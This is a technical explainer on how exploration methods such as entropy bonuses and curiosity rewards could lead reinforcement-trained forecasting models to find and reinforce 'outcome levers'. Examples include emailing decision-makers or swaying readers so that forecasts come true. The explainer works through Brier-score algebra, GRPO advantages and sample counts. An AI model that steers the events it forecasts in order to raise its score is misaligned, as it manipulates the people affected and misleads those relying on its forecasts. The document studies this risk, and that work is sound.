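# Entropy bonuses, curiosity rewards and the discovery of actions that influence outcomes

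## What is an outcome lever, and how could a trained predictor learn to use one?

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. It cannot learn to repeat an action it has never tried, so engineers add exploration methods, which widen the range of actions it tries during training. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its choices across many actions. Count-based rewards encourage it to reach situations it has rarely encountered, and curiosity rewards encourage it to reach situations it predicts badly.

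Entropy bonuses and curiosity rewards are meant to make models more capable, but they may have a side effect when a model forecasts events and its reward depends on how those events turn out. Such a model, called an outcome-scored predictor, can increase its reward by forecasting better or by making the event easier to forecast. An outcome lever is any action or forecast by which a predictor can change the event that determines its score. For example, a forecasting agent with an email account might write to the people whose decision it is forecasting. A widely read forecast might sway its readers without any further action by the model. If exploration leads a model to try outcome levers more often, it may also determine whether the model learns to rely on them.

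When people read a forecast and act on it, they can change the outcome it predicts, an effect researchers call performative prediction. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) describes a bank whose model rates a customer as likely to default. The bank charges that customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) measured a similar effect in an experiment with 201 people, in which an AI repeatedly predicted whether each person would take one box or both. When the AI always predicted both, its accuracy rose without any change to the AI, because people's behaviour shifted towards the prediction. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed roughly level. A trained predictor could learn to use this kind of effect if its learning rule reinforced the behaviour that produced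 the gain in accuracy.

### The score and a running example

The usual score for a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score: the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster with no skill who always answers 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out. Reinforcement learning needs a quantity to maximise, so developers take the negative of the Brier score as the reward, as Turtel and colleagues (2025) did in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With p for the forecast and y for the outcome:

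reward = −(p − y)²

Take an event with a 60% chance of happening. A model that forecasts 60% earns −0.16 if the event happens and −0.36 if it does not, which averages out at −0.24. That is barely better than answering 50% every time, and no skill in forecasting can improve on it, because the event really is that uncertain. Now suppose the model has a lever that raises the event's chance to 95%. If it pulls the lever and forecasts 95%, it earns −0.0475 on average, which cuts the loss to about a fifth. The other two combinations matter as well:

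| | Forecast 60% | Forecast 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the event alone (60% chance) | −0.24 | −0.3625 |
| Pull the lever (95% chance) | −0.17 | −0.0475 |

A little algebra shows where the gain comes from. If q is the event's true chance, then

average reward = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, and q(1 − q) is the unpredictability of the event, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls reducing the loss under present conditions "learning" and moving the world to conditions that permit a smaller loss "steering". The forecaster who says 60% has no error left to remove, so the whole improvement of 0.1925 comes from steering.

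The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probability. This guarantee depends on an assumption that most work on scoring rules leaves unstated. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated it in 1956: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever asked for the forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation once forecasts can influence a yes-or-no event. Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this is because all such rules give higher scores on average when the probabilities are more extreme, so they reward a forecaster who has influence for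 pushing events towards certainty.

### How training turns rewards into behaviour

Whether a model learns to take a higher-reward option depends on how training changes its policy, the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text, some of which may trigger a web search or another tool. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. A forecasting agent's rollout might contain several searches, some reasoning and a final probability. The reward is the number assigned to a rollout. Exploration is whatever keeps the model trying actions other than the ones it currently chooses most often.

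A policy gradient is a rule for adjusting the policy based on rewards. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) describes a simple version. The model stores a number for each action, called its preference, and is more likely to choose actions with higher preferences. Training samples one action and observes its reward, but not what the other actions would have earned. It then subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward so far, from the observed reward. If the result is positive, training raises the sampled action's preference and slightly lowers all the others, and if the result is negative, it does the reverse.

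Supervised learning doesn't use this trial and error. The trainer compares the model's output with a recorded answer and adjusts the model to shrink the gap. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which fits forecasts to labelled answers, with reinforcement learning, which optimises the reward of whole sampled attempts and so may change the intermediate actions as well as the final forecast. Sending an email or publishing a comment would be one such intermediate action.

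### Two gradients for the same score

To see the difference in the running example, suppose the model pulls the lever with probability π, which increases with a preference z. It forecasts p₀ when it leaves the event alone and p₁ when it pulls the lever. The gradient measures how the reward changes as each of these quantities changes.

In supervised training the outcome y enters the formula as a fixed number from a data file. The gradients are:

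- for p₀: 2(y − p₀), which averages 2(0.6 − p₀)
- for p₁: 2(y − p₁), which averages 2(0.95 − p₁)
- for z: 0

The forecasts settle at the correct values of 60% and 95%. Training neither strengthens nor weakens the preference for the lever, because that preference affects the reward only through y, which the calculation holds constant. A supervised model that occasionally pulled the lever by chance would learn to forecast 95% when it did, but it would not learn to pull the lever more often.

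A policy gradient works from the reward that each sampled action actually brought in. Once both forecasts are accurate, the average reward is −0.24 without the lever and −0.0475 with it, or −0.24 + 0.1925π over the whole policy. The gradient for z is then:

0.1925 × π(1 − π)

This is positive for every π between 0 and 1, so training favours the lever. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves the general identity, which is that the expected push on an action equals its probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which it beats the policy's average. The push is about 0.0019 at π = 1%, a hundredth of the difference in reward, and zero at π = 0.

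The rollouts that contained the lever scored better, so nobody had to write down a formula for how it works. The same calculation also shows that the lever has to change the event's probability. If it left the event at 60%, both actions would earn −0.24 and the policy gradient for z would also be zero. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reports a related identity for a model that picks one of several answers and receives 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the probability it gave to that answer. When the right answer is fixed in advance, the expected policy gradient is exactly half the supervised gradient of the Brier score, so both methods update the model in the same direction. In cases like these, influence on the outcome makes the two methods differ.

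The forecast itself may be the lever. Let f(p) be the event's chance once the model has announced p, and f′(p) the rate at which that chance responds to the announcement. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, derive both gradients for scoring rules in general. For the negative Brier score they become:

- supervised: 2(f(p) − p)
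- full: 2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1)

The extra quantity, f′(p)(2p − 1), is the reward for influence. When people follow the forecast, it pushes forecasts above 50% towards 100% and forecasts below 50% towards 0%. In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues note that gradient steps on observed outcomes omit this term, while a policy gradient includes it.

Suppose the public responds to the model's forecast, so that every ten points added to a forecast of 60% add five points to the event's chance. Supervised steps then average 0.6 − p and bring the forecast back to 60%, where it is accurate and earns −0.24. The full gradient is +0.1 at every value of p, so it raises the forecast all the way to 100%, where the event's chance is 80% and the average reward is −0.20. This forecast is wrong by twenty points but scores better than the accurate one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly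 mild assumptions about f, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability it brings about.

A forecaster can do harm even if its training doesn't reward influence. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run, where readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. Under their formula, supervised training moves a forecast that starts slightly above 60% up to 90%, and one that starts slightly below 60% down to 10%. The forecast still affects how likely a run is, although no part of the training selects it for the score it will bring.

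Supervised training can also fail to settle on a forecast. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Gradient descent on observed outcomes moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold, because 20% of these patients die when the forecast is above it and 90% die when it is below. A predictor that maximised its score would report exactly 70%. The patients would then get no extra care, 90% would die, and the average reward would be −0.13, compared with about −0.41 for a forecast just above the threshold.

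### Influence without a gradient through the world

Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if developers never differentiate through a forecast's effect on events.

The model may run its own search, either by design or as a result of training, and choose the forecast with the highest expected score. Selection pressures other than gradient descent may also favour influential models. Population-based training, for example, trains many models in parallel and replaces the worst with copies of the best, and competition between companies could have a similar effect. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a less obvious form of selection, in which developers choose between saved versions of a model according to the errors each made after deployment. Hudson's third route is generalisation: a model trained only on historical data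 may later be used where it can affect outcomes. Hudson's last route covers powerful models that developers build by some process other than gradient-based updating.

Generalisation is the hardest of these to judge. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, argue that a model trained on historical data may never learn to optimise outcomes, because its forecasts cannot change past events and it gains no advantage from trying to influence them. They also warn that a model may turn out to be optimising a different objective when it generalises to new predictions, so the lack of a training incentive does not settle whether the finished model will try to influence outcomes.

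Ordinary policy-gradient training belongs alongside Hudson's list. It uses gradients, but it estimates them from sampled rewards, which reflect an action's effect on the world, so the program doesn't compute a derivative of the world. Exploration matters most directly here because training picks up an action's effect by sampling the action.

### From an incentive to a learned habit

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between behaviour that would improve a model's performance and behaviour the model actually adopts. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.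 The paper's example is a system that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive the rest away is present. The incentive is hidden from an algorithm that never detects how its choices affect which users come back. Even a revealed incentive may not be pursued, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is too difficult.

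In the running example, pulling the lever scores 0.1925 more under both training rules, but only the policy gradient can reflect this incentive. Whether the model then pursues it in a finite training run depends on whether the lever is available, training samples it, and the reward reinforces it.

A lever is available if the model can take some action that would change the event in a way that raises its score. The event must still be undecided, so forecasters that train on resolved questions, like the agents in *AlphaBet* (2026), have no lever. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on events that have yet to happen. Even then, an agent has no lever if it can only search the web and submit a probability that nobody reads.

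Exploration methods change which actions a predictor samples, which can affect whether it finds a lever. A predictor that only makes small adjustments to its forecast may never find a lever that requires a very different action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note more generally that when the loss has several separate minima, finding the best one requires exploring the whole range of options instead of improving step by step from the current one.

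Reinforcement can fail even after the model has pulled the lever. The benefit may arrive too late to count. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a simple policy-gradient learner came to ignore an incentive because the benefit came one step after the reward it was maximising. The model can also be unlucky. Even when it pulls the lever and forecasts 95%, the event fails to happen one time in twenty. The reward on that rollout is −0.9025, and the update pushes the model away from the lever. The order of discovery also matters. A model that pulls the lever while still forecasting 60% raises its average reward from −0.24 to −0.17, and correcting the forecast afterwards raises it to −0.0475. A model that first tries the 95% forecast without the lever drops to an average of −0.3625, and training pushes it back to the 60% forecast.

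## How many samples does it take to find a rare lever and reinforce it?

Training can reinforce a lever only after the model has sampled it. Let p be the probability that a single rollout contains the lever, and suppose that training draws N rollouts independently while p stays the same. Each rollout lacks the lever with probability 1 − p, and all N of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore:

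chance of at least one discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^N

On average, Np of the rollouts will contain the lever. When this expected count is far below one, the chance of discovery is almost equal to the count, and when it is well above one, discovery is nearly certain.

The value of p can easily be very small, because a lever may require several unusual choices in a row. Three choices that each have a 1% chance give a p of one in a million. The table applies the formula to a training run with 2,048 rollouts a step for 500 steps, or about a million rollouts. The last column gives the average wait for a first discovery if training continued until one occurred.

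| Chance per rollout (p) | Expected count | Chance of discovery in 500 steps | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 0.01 | 1% | 49,000 steps |
| 10^-7 | 0.1 | 10% | 4,900 steps |
| 10^-6 | 1 | 64% | 490 steps |
| 10^-5 | 10 | over 99.99% | 49 steps |
| 10^-4 | 102 | practically certain | 5 steps |

Suppose an exploration method makes the lever ten times as likely. If p rises from 10^-7 to 10^-6, the share of runs that find the lever rises from 10% to 64%. If p rises from 10^-5 to 10^-4, nearly every run finds the lever either way, but after about 5 steps instead of 49. Extra exploration therefore affects whether a run finds a lever only when the expected count is near or below one, and at higher counts it just helps the run find the lever sooner.

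The threshold depends on the size of the run. *FutureWorld* sampled four rollouts for each of 500 questions a day, for eight days. It dropped questions from training if their outcomes could not be retrieved on schedule, which was the case for about 36% of questions in a five-day check. At that rate, roughly 10,300 scored rollouts would remain. If agents trained on that scale had a lever, they would have a 64% chance of discovering it if p were about 10^-4. Sampling more rollouts per prompt also makes discovery happen earlier, and *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives this as the reason some coding models began to exploit flawed tests sooner.

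### When more samples do not help

A model may give almost no probability to an option that looks easy to find. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows this with a small game in which a model presses one of two coloured buttons, then one of three, then one of three again. Only one of the 18 possible sequences earns a reward. Before training, the model mostly chose green-blue-red or red-blue-green. When green-blue-red was the winning sequence, the model succeeded in 60% of its attempts at first and 100% within eight updates. There were no successes in groups of 256 attempts when the winning sequence was red-red-green, and the success rate was still zero after eight updates.

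A player pressing buttons at random would fail every time in only about one in two million groups of 256 attempts. The unsuccessful run also had more attempts per update than the successful one, 256 against 16, so a shortage of attempts does not explain the difference. However, p could still have been slightly above zero. If it were 1%, about 8% of such groups would contain no success.

An exploration method helps a model discover a lever only if it makes the model more likely to use that lever. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a version of this for training that gives the model hints on some of its attempts. For a fixed total number of attempts, hints improve the chance of finding a success exactly when a hinted attempt is more likely to succeed than an unhinted one. By the same reasoning, a bonus that makes a forecaster's wording more varied without making the forecaster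 more likely to send the email doesn't help it discover that lever.

The formula also assumes that p stays constant, whereas training on other behaviour can reduce it. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analyse training that samples a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces the successful ones. If the group contains a common kind of success but not a rare kind, the update can take probability away from the rare kind even as the overall success rate rises. Let μ be the chance of any success, τ the chance of the rare kind, and G the number of attempts in the group. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures but no rare success is:

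(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

With μ at 50% and τ at 1%, this probability is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8 and 8% for groups of 256. The risk is greatest at intermediate sizes because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare success. Plyusov and colleagues found signs of this in a language model trained on maths. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the model trained with groups of 8 did better on single attempts than the one trained with groups of 2, but it was less likely to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts.

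A falling p can greatly reduce the chance of discovering a lever near the threshold. Suppose p starts at 10^-6 and halves every 50 steps. Over the 500-step run, the expected count is then 0.15 instead of 1.02, and the chance of discovery is 14% instead of 64%. An exploration method that only kept p from shrinking would bring the chance back to 64%.

### What happens after a first success

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt. For each prompt, GRPO samples G rollouts, scores them and gives each one an advantage:

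advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model attempts a maths question four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

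If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the reward produces no update. Bay and Yearick (2026) call such a group silent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Using a model's recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be silent.

Now suppose that rewards are pass or fail, and that one rollout passes because it contains a lever while the others fail. The group average is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The successful rollout's advantage is then:

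(1 − 1/G) ÷ (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

A single success has an advantage of 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. The rarer the success within its group, the larger its advantage.

The model moves less than the advantage suggests, because the update averages over the whole group. Bay and Yearick prove that with pass/fail rewards, the update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average gradient directions of the successes and the failures. The multiplier for a single success is 0.24 in a group of 16 and 0.12 in a group of 64, compared with 0.5 when half the group succeeds. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which lowers the multipliers for a single success to 0.06 and 0.015. The division therefore increases the update by the largest factor when successes are rare.

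An update based on one success is also unreliable. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that such an update estimates what successful rollouts have in common from a single example. GRPO gives every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout the same advantage. If a forecaster sends a useful email after three pointless searches, the update reinforces the searches along with the email, and only further successes can distinguish the useful action from the pointless ones.

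Those further successes may take a long time to arrive. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that the success probability under GRPO follows a recursion from one iteration to the next. A simpler calculation shows why the size of each increase matters. A lever with a p of 10^-5 first appears after 49 steps on average. If each success doubles p, the next waits average about 24, 12 and 6 steps, and the lever becomes common within about 100 steps. If each success raises p by only 10%, the waits add up to about 540 steps, which is longer than a 500-step run. A lever that starts at 10^-6 needs nearly 1,000 steps on average even if every success doubles p. Most 500-step runs would find it, but many would end before it spread. Earlier discovery can therefore determine whether a lever becomes common during a run, even when the lever was almost certain to be found eventually.

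### Why the lever and the forecast must appear together

Forecasting rewards are noisier than pass/fail rewards on a maths problem, because a good forecast can score badly by chance. In the running example, a 60% forecast without the lever scores either −0.16 or −0.36, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Pulling the lever without changing the forecast raises the average reward by only 0.07.

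A single pull of this kind is impossible to distinguish from luck. It earns −0.16 in 95% of cases, and an ordinary rollout earns the same in 60% of cases. About eight pulls would be needed for their average reward to be two standard errors above what luck would produce. At a p of 10^-5, eight pulls take about 390 of the 500 steps. A policy gradient updates the model before that much evidence accumulates, and on average its updates favour the lever. But lucky rollouts without the lever produce updates of similar size that favour whatever else those rollouts contained.

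*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* measured how much this kind of luck can matter. The experiment took school maths questions with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and drew a yes or no outcome with that probability. The model's reward depended on the drawn outcome. In one run, the model performed nearly as well as one trained on the true answers. In another, with different random draws, its performance was closer to that of a model rewarded only for writing its answer in the right format.

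To get the full gain of 0.1925, the model must pull the lever and forecast about 95% in the same rollout. The probability of doing both is p times the chance that the model forecasts about 95% after pulling the lever. If p is 10^-5 and the model makes that forecast after one pull in a hundred, the probability of both is 10^-7, and only 10% of runs will sample the combination. But a language model that works out what its email is likely to achieve may raise its forecast without further training, and it would then do both nearly as often as it pulls the lever.

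Whether the model can instead learn the lever first and the matching forecast later depends on how training assigns outcomes to rollouts.

### When a whole group shares one outcome

A real event resolves only once. *FutureWorld* samples all four rollouts for a question before the event resolves and scores them against the same outcome. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also describes training that scores a group of forecasts against one outcome. If one rollout in a live group sends an email that changes the event, the change affects every rollout in the group.

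The table compares the average reward of one rollout that differs from the rest of its group with that of the others, which all leave the event alone and forecast 60%. The middle column is for a simulator that runs a separate copy of the world for each rollout, and the right-hand column is for a real event that all the rollouts share. The figures are calculated from the running example, not measured in a training run.

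| What the one rollout does | Gain with separate outcomes | Gain with a shared outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls the lever, forecasts 60% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Pulls the lever, forecasts 95% | 0.1925 | 0.1225 |
| Leaves the event alone, forecasts 95% | −0.1225 | −0.1225 |

With a shared outcome, the lever raises the other rollouts' average reward from −0.24 to −0.17. A rollout that pulls the lever and forecasts 60% earns the same as the rest, so GRPO gives it no advantage. If it forecasts 95%, it still beats them by 0.1225, which is the squared gap between their forecast of 60% and the new probability of 95%. (The group average includes the rollout itself, which reduces this slightly, to 0.115 in a group of 16.)

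Bay and Yearick note that subtracting an average reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged as long as this baseline does not depend on the action. Here it does, because pulling the lever raises the reward of every rollout in the group. The subtraction cancels the benefit of changing the event and leaves only the benefit of forecasting it better than the rest of the group. Another rollout that forecast 95% by accident, without pulling the lever, would receive the same advantage. GRPO reinforces pulling the lever only because it tends to occur in the same rollout as the better forecast.

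This rules out the two-stage route. A model that pulls the lever without changing its forecast scores no better than its group, so it has to sample the lever and a better forecast together. The forecast doesn't have to be perfect, since 70% would still beat the group by 0.06. The advantage also disappears if the other rollouts forecast 95% too, because the lever then helps them all equally. If each rollout has its own outcome, however, pulling the lever does give an advantage when all rollouts forecast 95%. Those that don't pull it average −0.3625, so pulling it gains 0.315.

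Dividing by the standard deviation can produce that overconfidence. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 forecasts 95%, the others forecast 60%, and none of them pulls the lever. The 95% forecast gets an advantage of +3.9 if the event happens and −3.9 if it does not, regardless of the size of the reward gap. Because the event happens 60% of the time, the advantage averages about +0.8, even though the 95% forecast scores worse on average than the 60% forecasts. With the lever pulled, the average is about +3.5.

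*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports a similar problem. After standard GRPO training without safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale. Removing the division reduced the share to 7.9%. The paper argues that a model needs large penalties for confident mistakes to learn calibration, and that the division shrinks them. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, also describes training without the division. It adds that rollouts in a group almost never tie, because different forecasts of a fixed outcome earn different rewards. This avoids most silent groups, but it does not help reinforce the lever when the rollout that pulls it makes the same forecast as the others.

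If training compared each reward with the average on earlier questions instead of the group's average, a single use of the lever would barely affect the baseline, and a rollout that pulled it would keep nearly the full gain of 0.07 or 0.1925. The same is true under ordinary GRPO if each rollout runs in its own simulated world. A predictor could therefore learn a lever in two stages in a simulator but fail to learn it on live events because it never samples the lever and a suitable forecast together.

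## How does an entropy bonus change which actions are sampled?

How long it takes to first sample a rare action that influences the outcome depends on p, the chance that a single rollout contains that action. An entropy bonus can raise p before there is any evidence that the action increases reward.

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. If the policy chooses action a with probability π(a), then

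entropy = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where the sum runs over every available action and the logarithm is natural. Take a forecaster that can only leave the event alone or pull the lever. Its entropy is 0 if it never pulls the lever, 0.06 if it does so 1% of the time, 0.33 at 10% and 0.69 at 50%, which is the maximum for two actions. Above 50% the entropy falls again. Moving from 0% to 10% adds 0.33 and moving from 40% to 50% adds only 0.02, so the bonus pays far more for trying a neglected action occasionally than for evening out a close choice.

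*Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Williams and Peng, 1991) added entropy maximisation to REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. The variant did especially well on hierarchically organised tasks. A3C (2016) and PPO (2017), which became standard methods for games and robotics, also used an entropy term, as Shen (2025) recounts in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) made entropy part of the goal. Its simulated robots had to succeed at a task "while acting as randomly as possible", and a weight α set how much randomness counted relative to reward.

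### The policy that the bonus favours

Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), which is zero when the two policies match. With both terms, training maximises

average reward + α × entropy − β × divergence

To find the best policy, add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative for each action to zero. With r(a) for the average reward of action a, this gives:

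r(a) − α(log π(a) + 1) − β(log π(a) − log π_ref(a) + 1) + λ = 0

Collecting the log π(a) terms, dividing by α + β and taking exponentials gives

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(r(a)/(α+β))

*FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) derives the same form for robot control, using the policy that collected the latest data as the reference. This form reduces to the result in *Learning When to Think* (2026) when there is no entropy bonus, and to the result in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) when there is no divergence penalty.

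The factor π_ref(a)^(β/(α+β)) gives more weight to actions that are common under the reference policy. Its exponent is below 1 whenever there is a bonus, which shrinks the gaps between common and rare actions. The factor exp(r(a)/(α+β)) gives more weight to actions with high reward. The sum α + β acts as a temperature, so a given difference in reward has a larger effect when the sum is smaller.

Both weights appear in that sum because the divergence penalty already contains an entropy bonus. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) split the penalty into one part that rewards entropy and another that rewards outputs that are likely under the reference policy. *Will it Blend?* (2018) notes that an entropy bonus equals, up to a constant, a penalty for diverging from a policy that chooses every action equally often.

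The formula describes where training would end if the reward of every action were known. A learner that has never sampled the lever has no information about its reward r, and until it samples the lever, only the reference factor can raise the lever's probability.

### Before training has found the lever

Suppose the reference policy takes one usual action 99% of the time and each of 10,000 rare actions with probability 10^-6. One rare action is the lever, the others are useless, and the policy has not yet learned any difference in reward between them. If α equals β, the exponent is one half, so the new probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the old ones. The probability of the usual action drops to about 9%, and that of each rare action rises about 91-fold, to 9 × 10^-5.

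The table repeats the calculation for smaller bonuses. The last column assumes the same run of about a million rollouts as before, with the policy at its optimum throughout.

| α as a share of β | Usual action | Each rare action | Chance of finding the lever in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 98.9% | 1.1 × 10^-6 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 3.4 × 10^-6 | 97% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.1 × 10^-5 | practically certain |

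The bonus raises the probability of each of the 9,999 useless actions exactly as much as the lever's. With α equal to β, about 91% of rollouts are wasted on useless actions. A bonus a tenth as large seems worthwhile here, since it more than triples the lever's probability p while raising the wasted share only from 1% to 3.4%.

The way training moves the policy explains why the lift is so indiscriminate. For a policy that stores one preference per action, the bonus pushes each preference by

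α × π(a) × (−log π(a) − entropy)

At the start of the example, this push is −0.137α for the usual action and about +0.000014α for each rare one. Nearly all the change comes from pushing the usual action down, which raises the probability of every other action by the same proportion. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the training algorithm can calculate this push even for actions that have never appeared in a rollout.

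Real language models have a longer tail of useless options than the example. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B, which has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, gave fewer than five tokens on average a probability above 10^-6. A uniform choice among the whole vocabulary would have an entropy of 11.9, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two sensible words. Most of the entropy available at any point in a text therefore comes from spreading probability over tokens that make no sense there.

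Shen tested how much this matters in an artificial task with 100,000 actions. An entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but did not help when fewer than five were. A task with one useful action among many useless ones resembles the case with fewer than five optimal actions.

This is why developers keep the bonus small. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with a weight of 0.005. By step 40, its choice of first word was nearly uniform over the vocabulary and its answers were mostly meaningless. A weight of 0.001 did not cause this. Even a completely random model would earn a bonus of only about 0.06 per answer (0.005 × 11.9), while a correct answer earned 1, so maximizing the combined reward and bonus does not explain the failure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that each uncertain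 word makes the following words more uncertain. Silent groups may also contribute, because they produce no update from the reward while the bonus still acts on every token.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that an entropy bonus with too small a weight fails to prevent entropy collapse. It also reports strong results both with and without an explicit bonus.

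The effect of even a small bonus can build up if developers keep replacing the reference policy with the current one. Sanokowski and colleagues show that, with fixed reward estimates and exact updates, the policy converges to the one the entropy bonus alone would favour, and β only affects how quickly it converges. In the example with α equal to β, a second round would take the square root again and cut the probability of the usual action from 9% to 0.3%.

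### After training has found the lever

Late in training, the same bonus makes the model pull the lever less often. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to pull the lever or leave the event alone, and the model has learned that pulling it earns 0.1925 more reward. The reference probabilities cancel, so the odds in favour of pulling the lever are exp(0.1925/(α+β)). At an effective temperature α + β of 0.1, the model pulls the lever in 87% of its choices. At 0.01, it does so in all but a few choices in a billion.

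Slocum and colleagues give a similar example with human preferences. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, training with a β of 0.1 and no separate bonus produces a model that gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. They add that the entropy bonuses used in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than those they needed to keep answers diverse. At ordinary settings, the bonus will therefore often have little effect late in training on how often a clearly better action is sampled.

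When the two actions do not start out equally likely, the optimum for a choice between them is:

log-odds of the lever = (0.1925 − β × K) ÷ (α + β)

Here K is the logarithm of how many times more often the reference policy leaves the event alone. For a lever that starts at 10^-6, K is 13.8. Before training has sampled the lever, the learner behaves as if the 0.1925 were zero. With β at 0.01, the model would pull the lever at these rates:

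| α | Before its reward is known | Once its reward is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 62% |

The weight α appears only in the denominator, so a larger bonus moves the odds towards even from either side. The agent then pulls an unknown lever more often and a known one less often. With only two actions, the bonus can't change which is more likely. That depends on β, and the lever is more likely if β is below about 0.014.

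Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, describe how rewarding improbable responses raises entropy and rewarding probable ones lowers it. In a two-way choice, the entropy bonus and the lever's reward therefore both encourage pulling the lever until the model pulls it half the time. After that, the reward still encourages pulling, but the bonus discourages it. A bonus that faded during training would help the model discover the lever without discouraging its use later.

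Some methods, such as that of Sanokowski and colleagues, do the reverse and raise α whenever entropy drops below a target. If such a method kept the entropy of a two-way choice at or above 0.33, the model could not pull the lever more than about 90% of the time, however large the reward.

### Varied words and varied plans

So far each action has been a single choice, but a language model writes a rollout one token at a time. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures entropy at each token, over all the tokens the model might have written at that point. Chen and colleagues define it over whole responses. The entropy over whole responses equals the sum of the token entropies in a response, averaged over the responses the model might write.

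Neither measure shows whether the model varies what it does. Suppose a forecaster makes 200 even choices between pairs of synonyms but never tries to influence the event. Its responses have an entropy of 139 nats. An even choice about whether to email the decision-maker would add only 0.69 nats, the same as one more pair of synonyms, so a bonus on either kind of entropy rewards both equally. Entropy over plans would group responses that do the same thing, but someone would first have to decide which responses count as the same.

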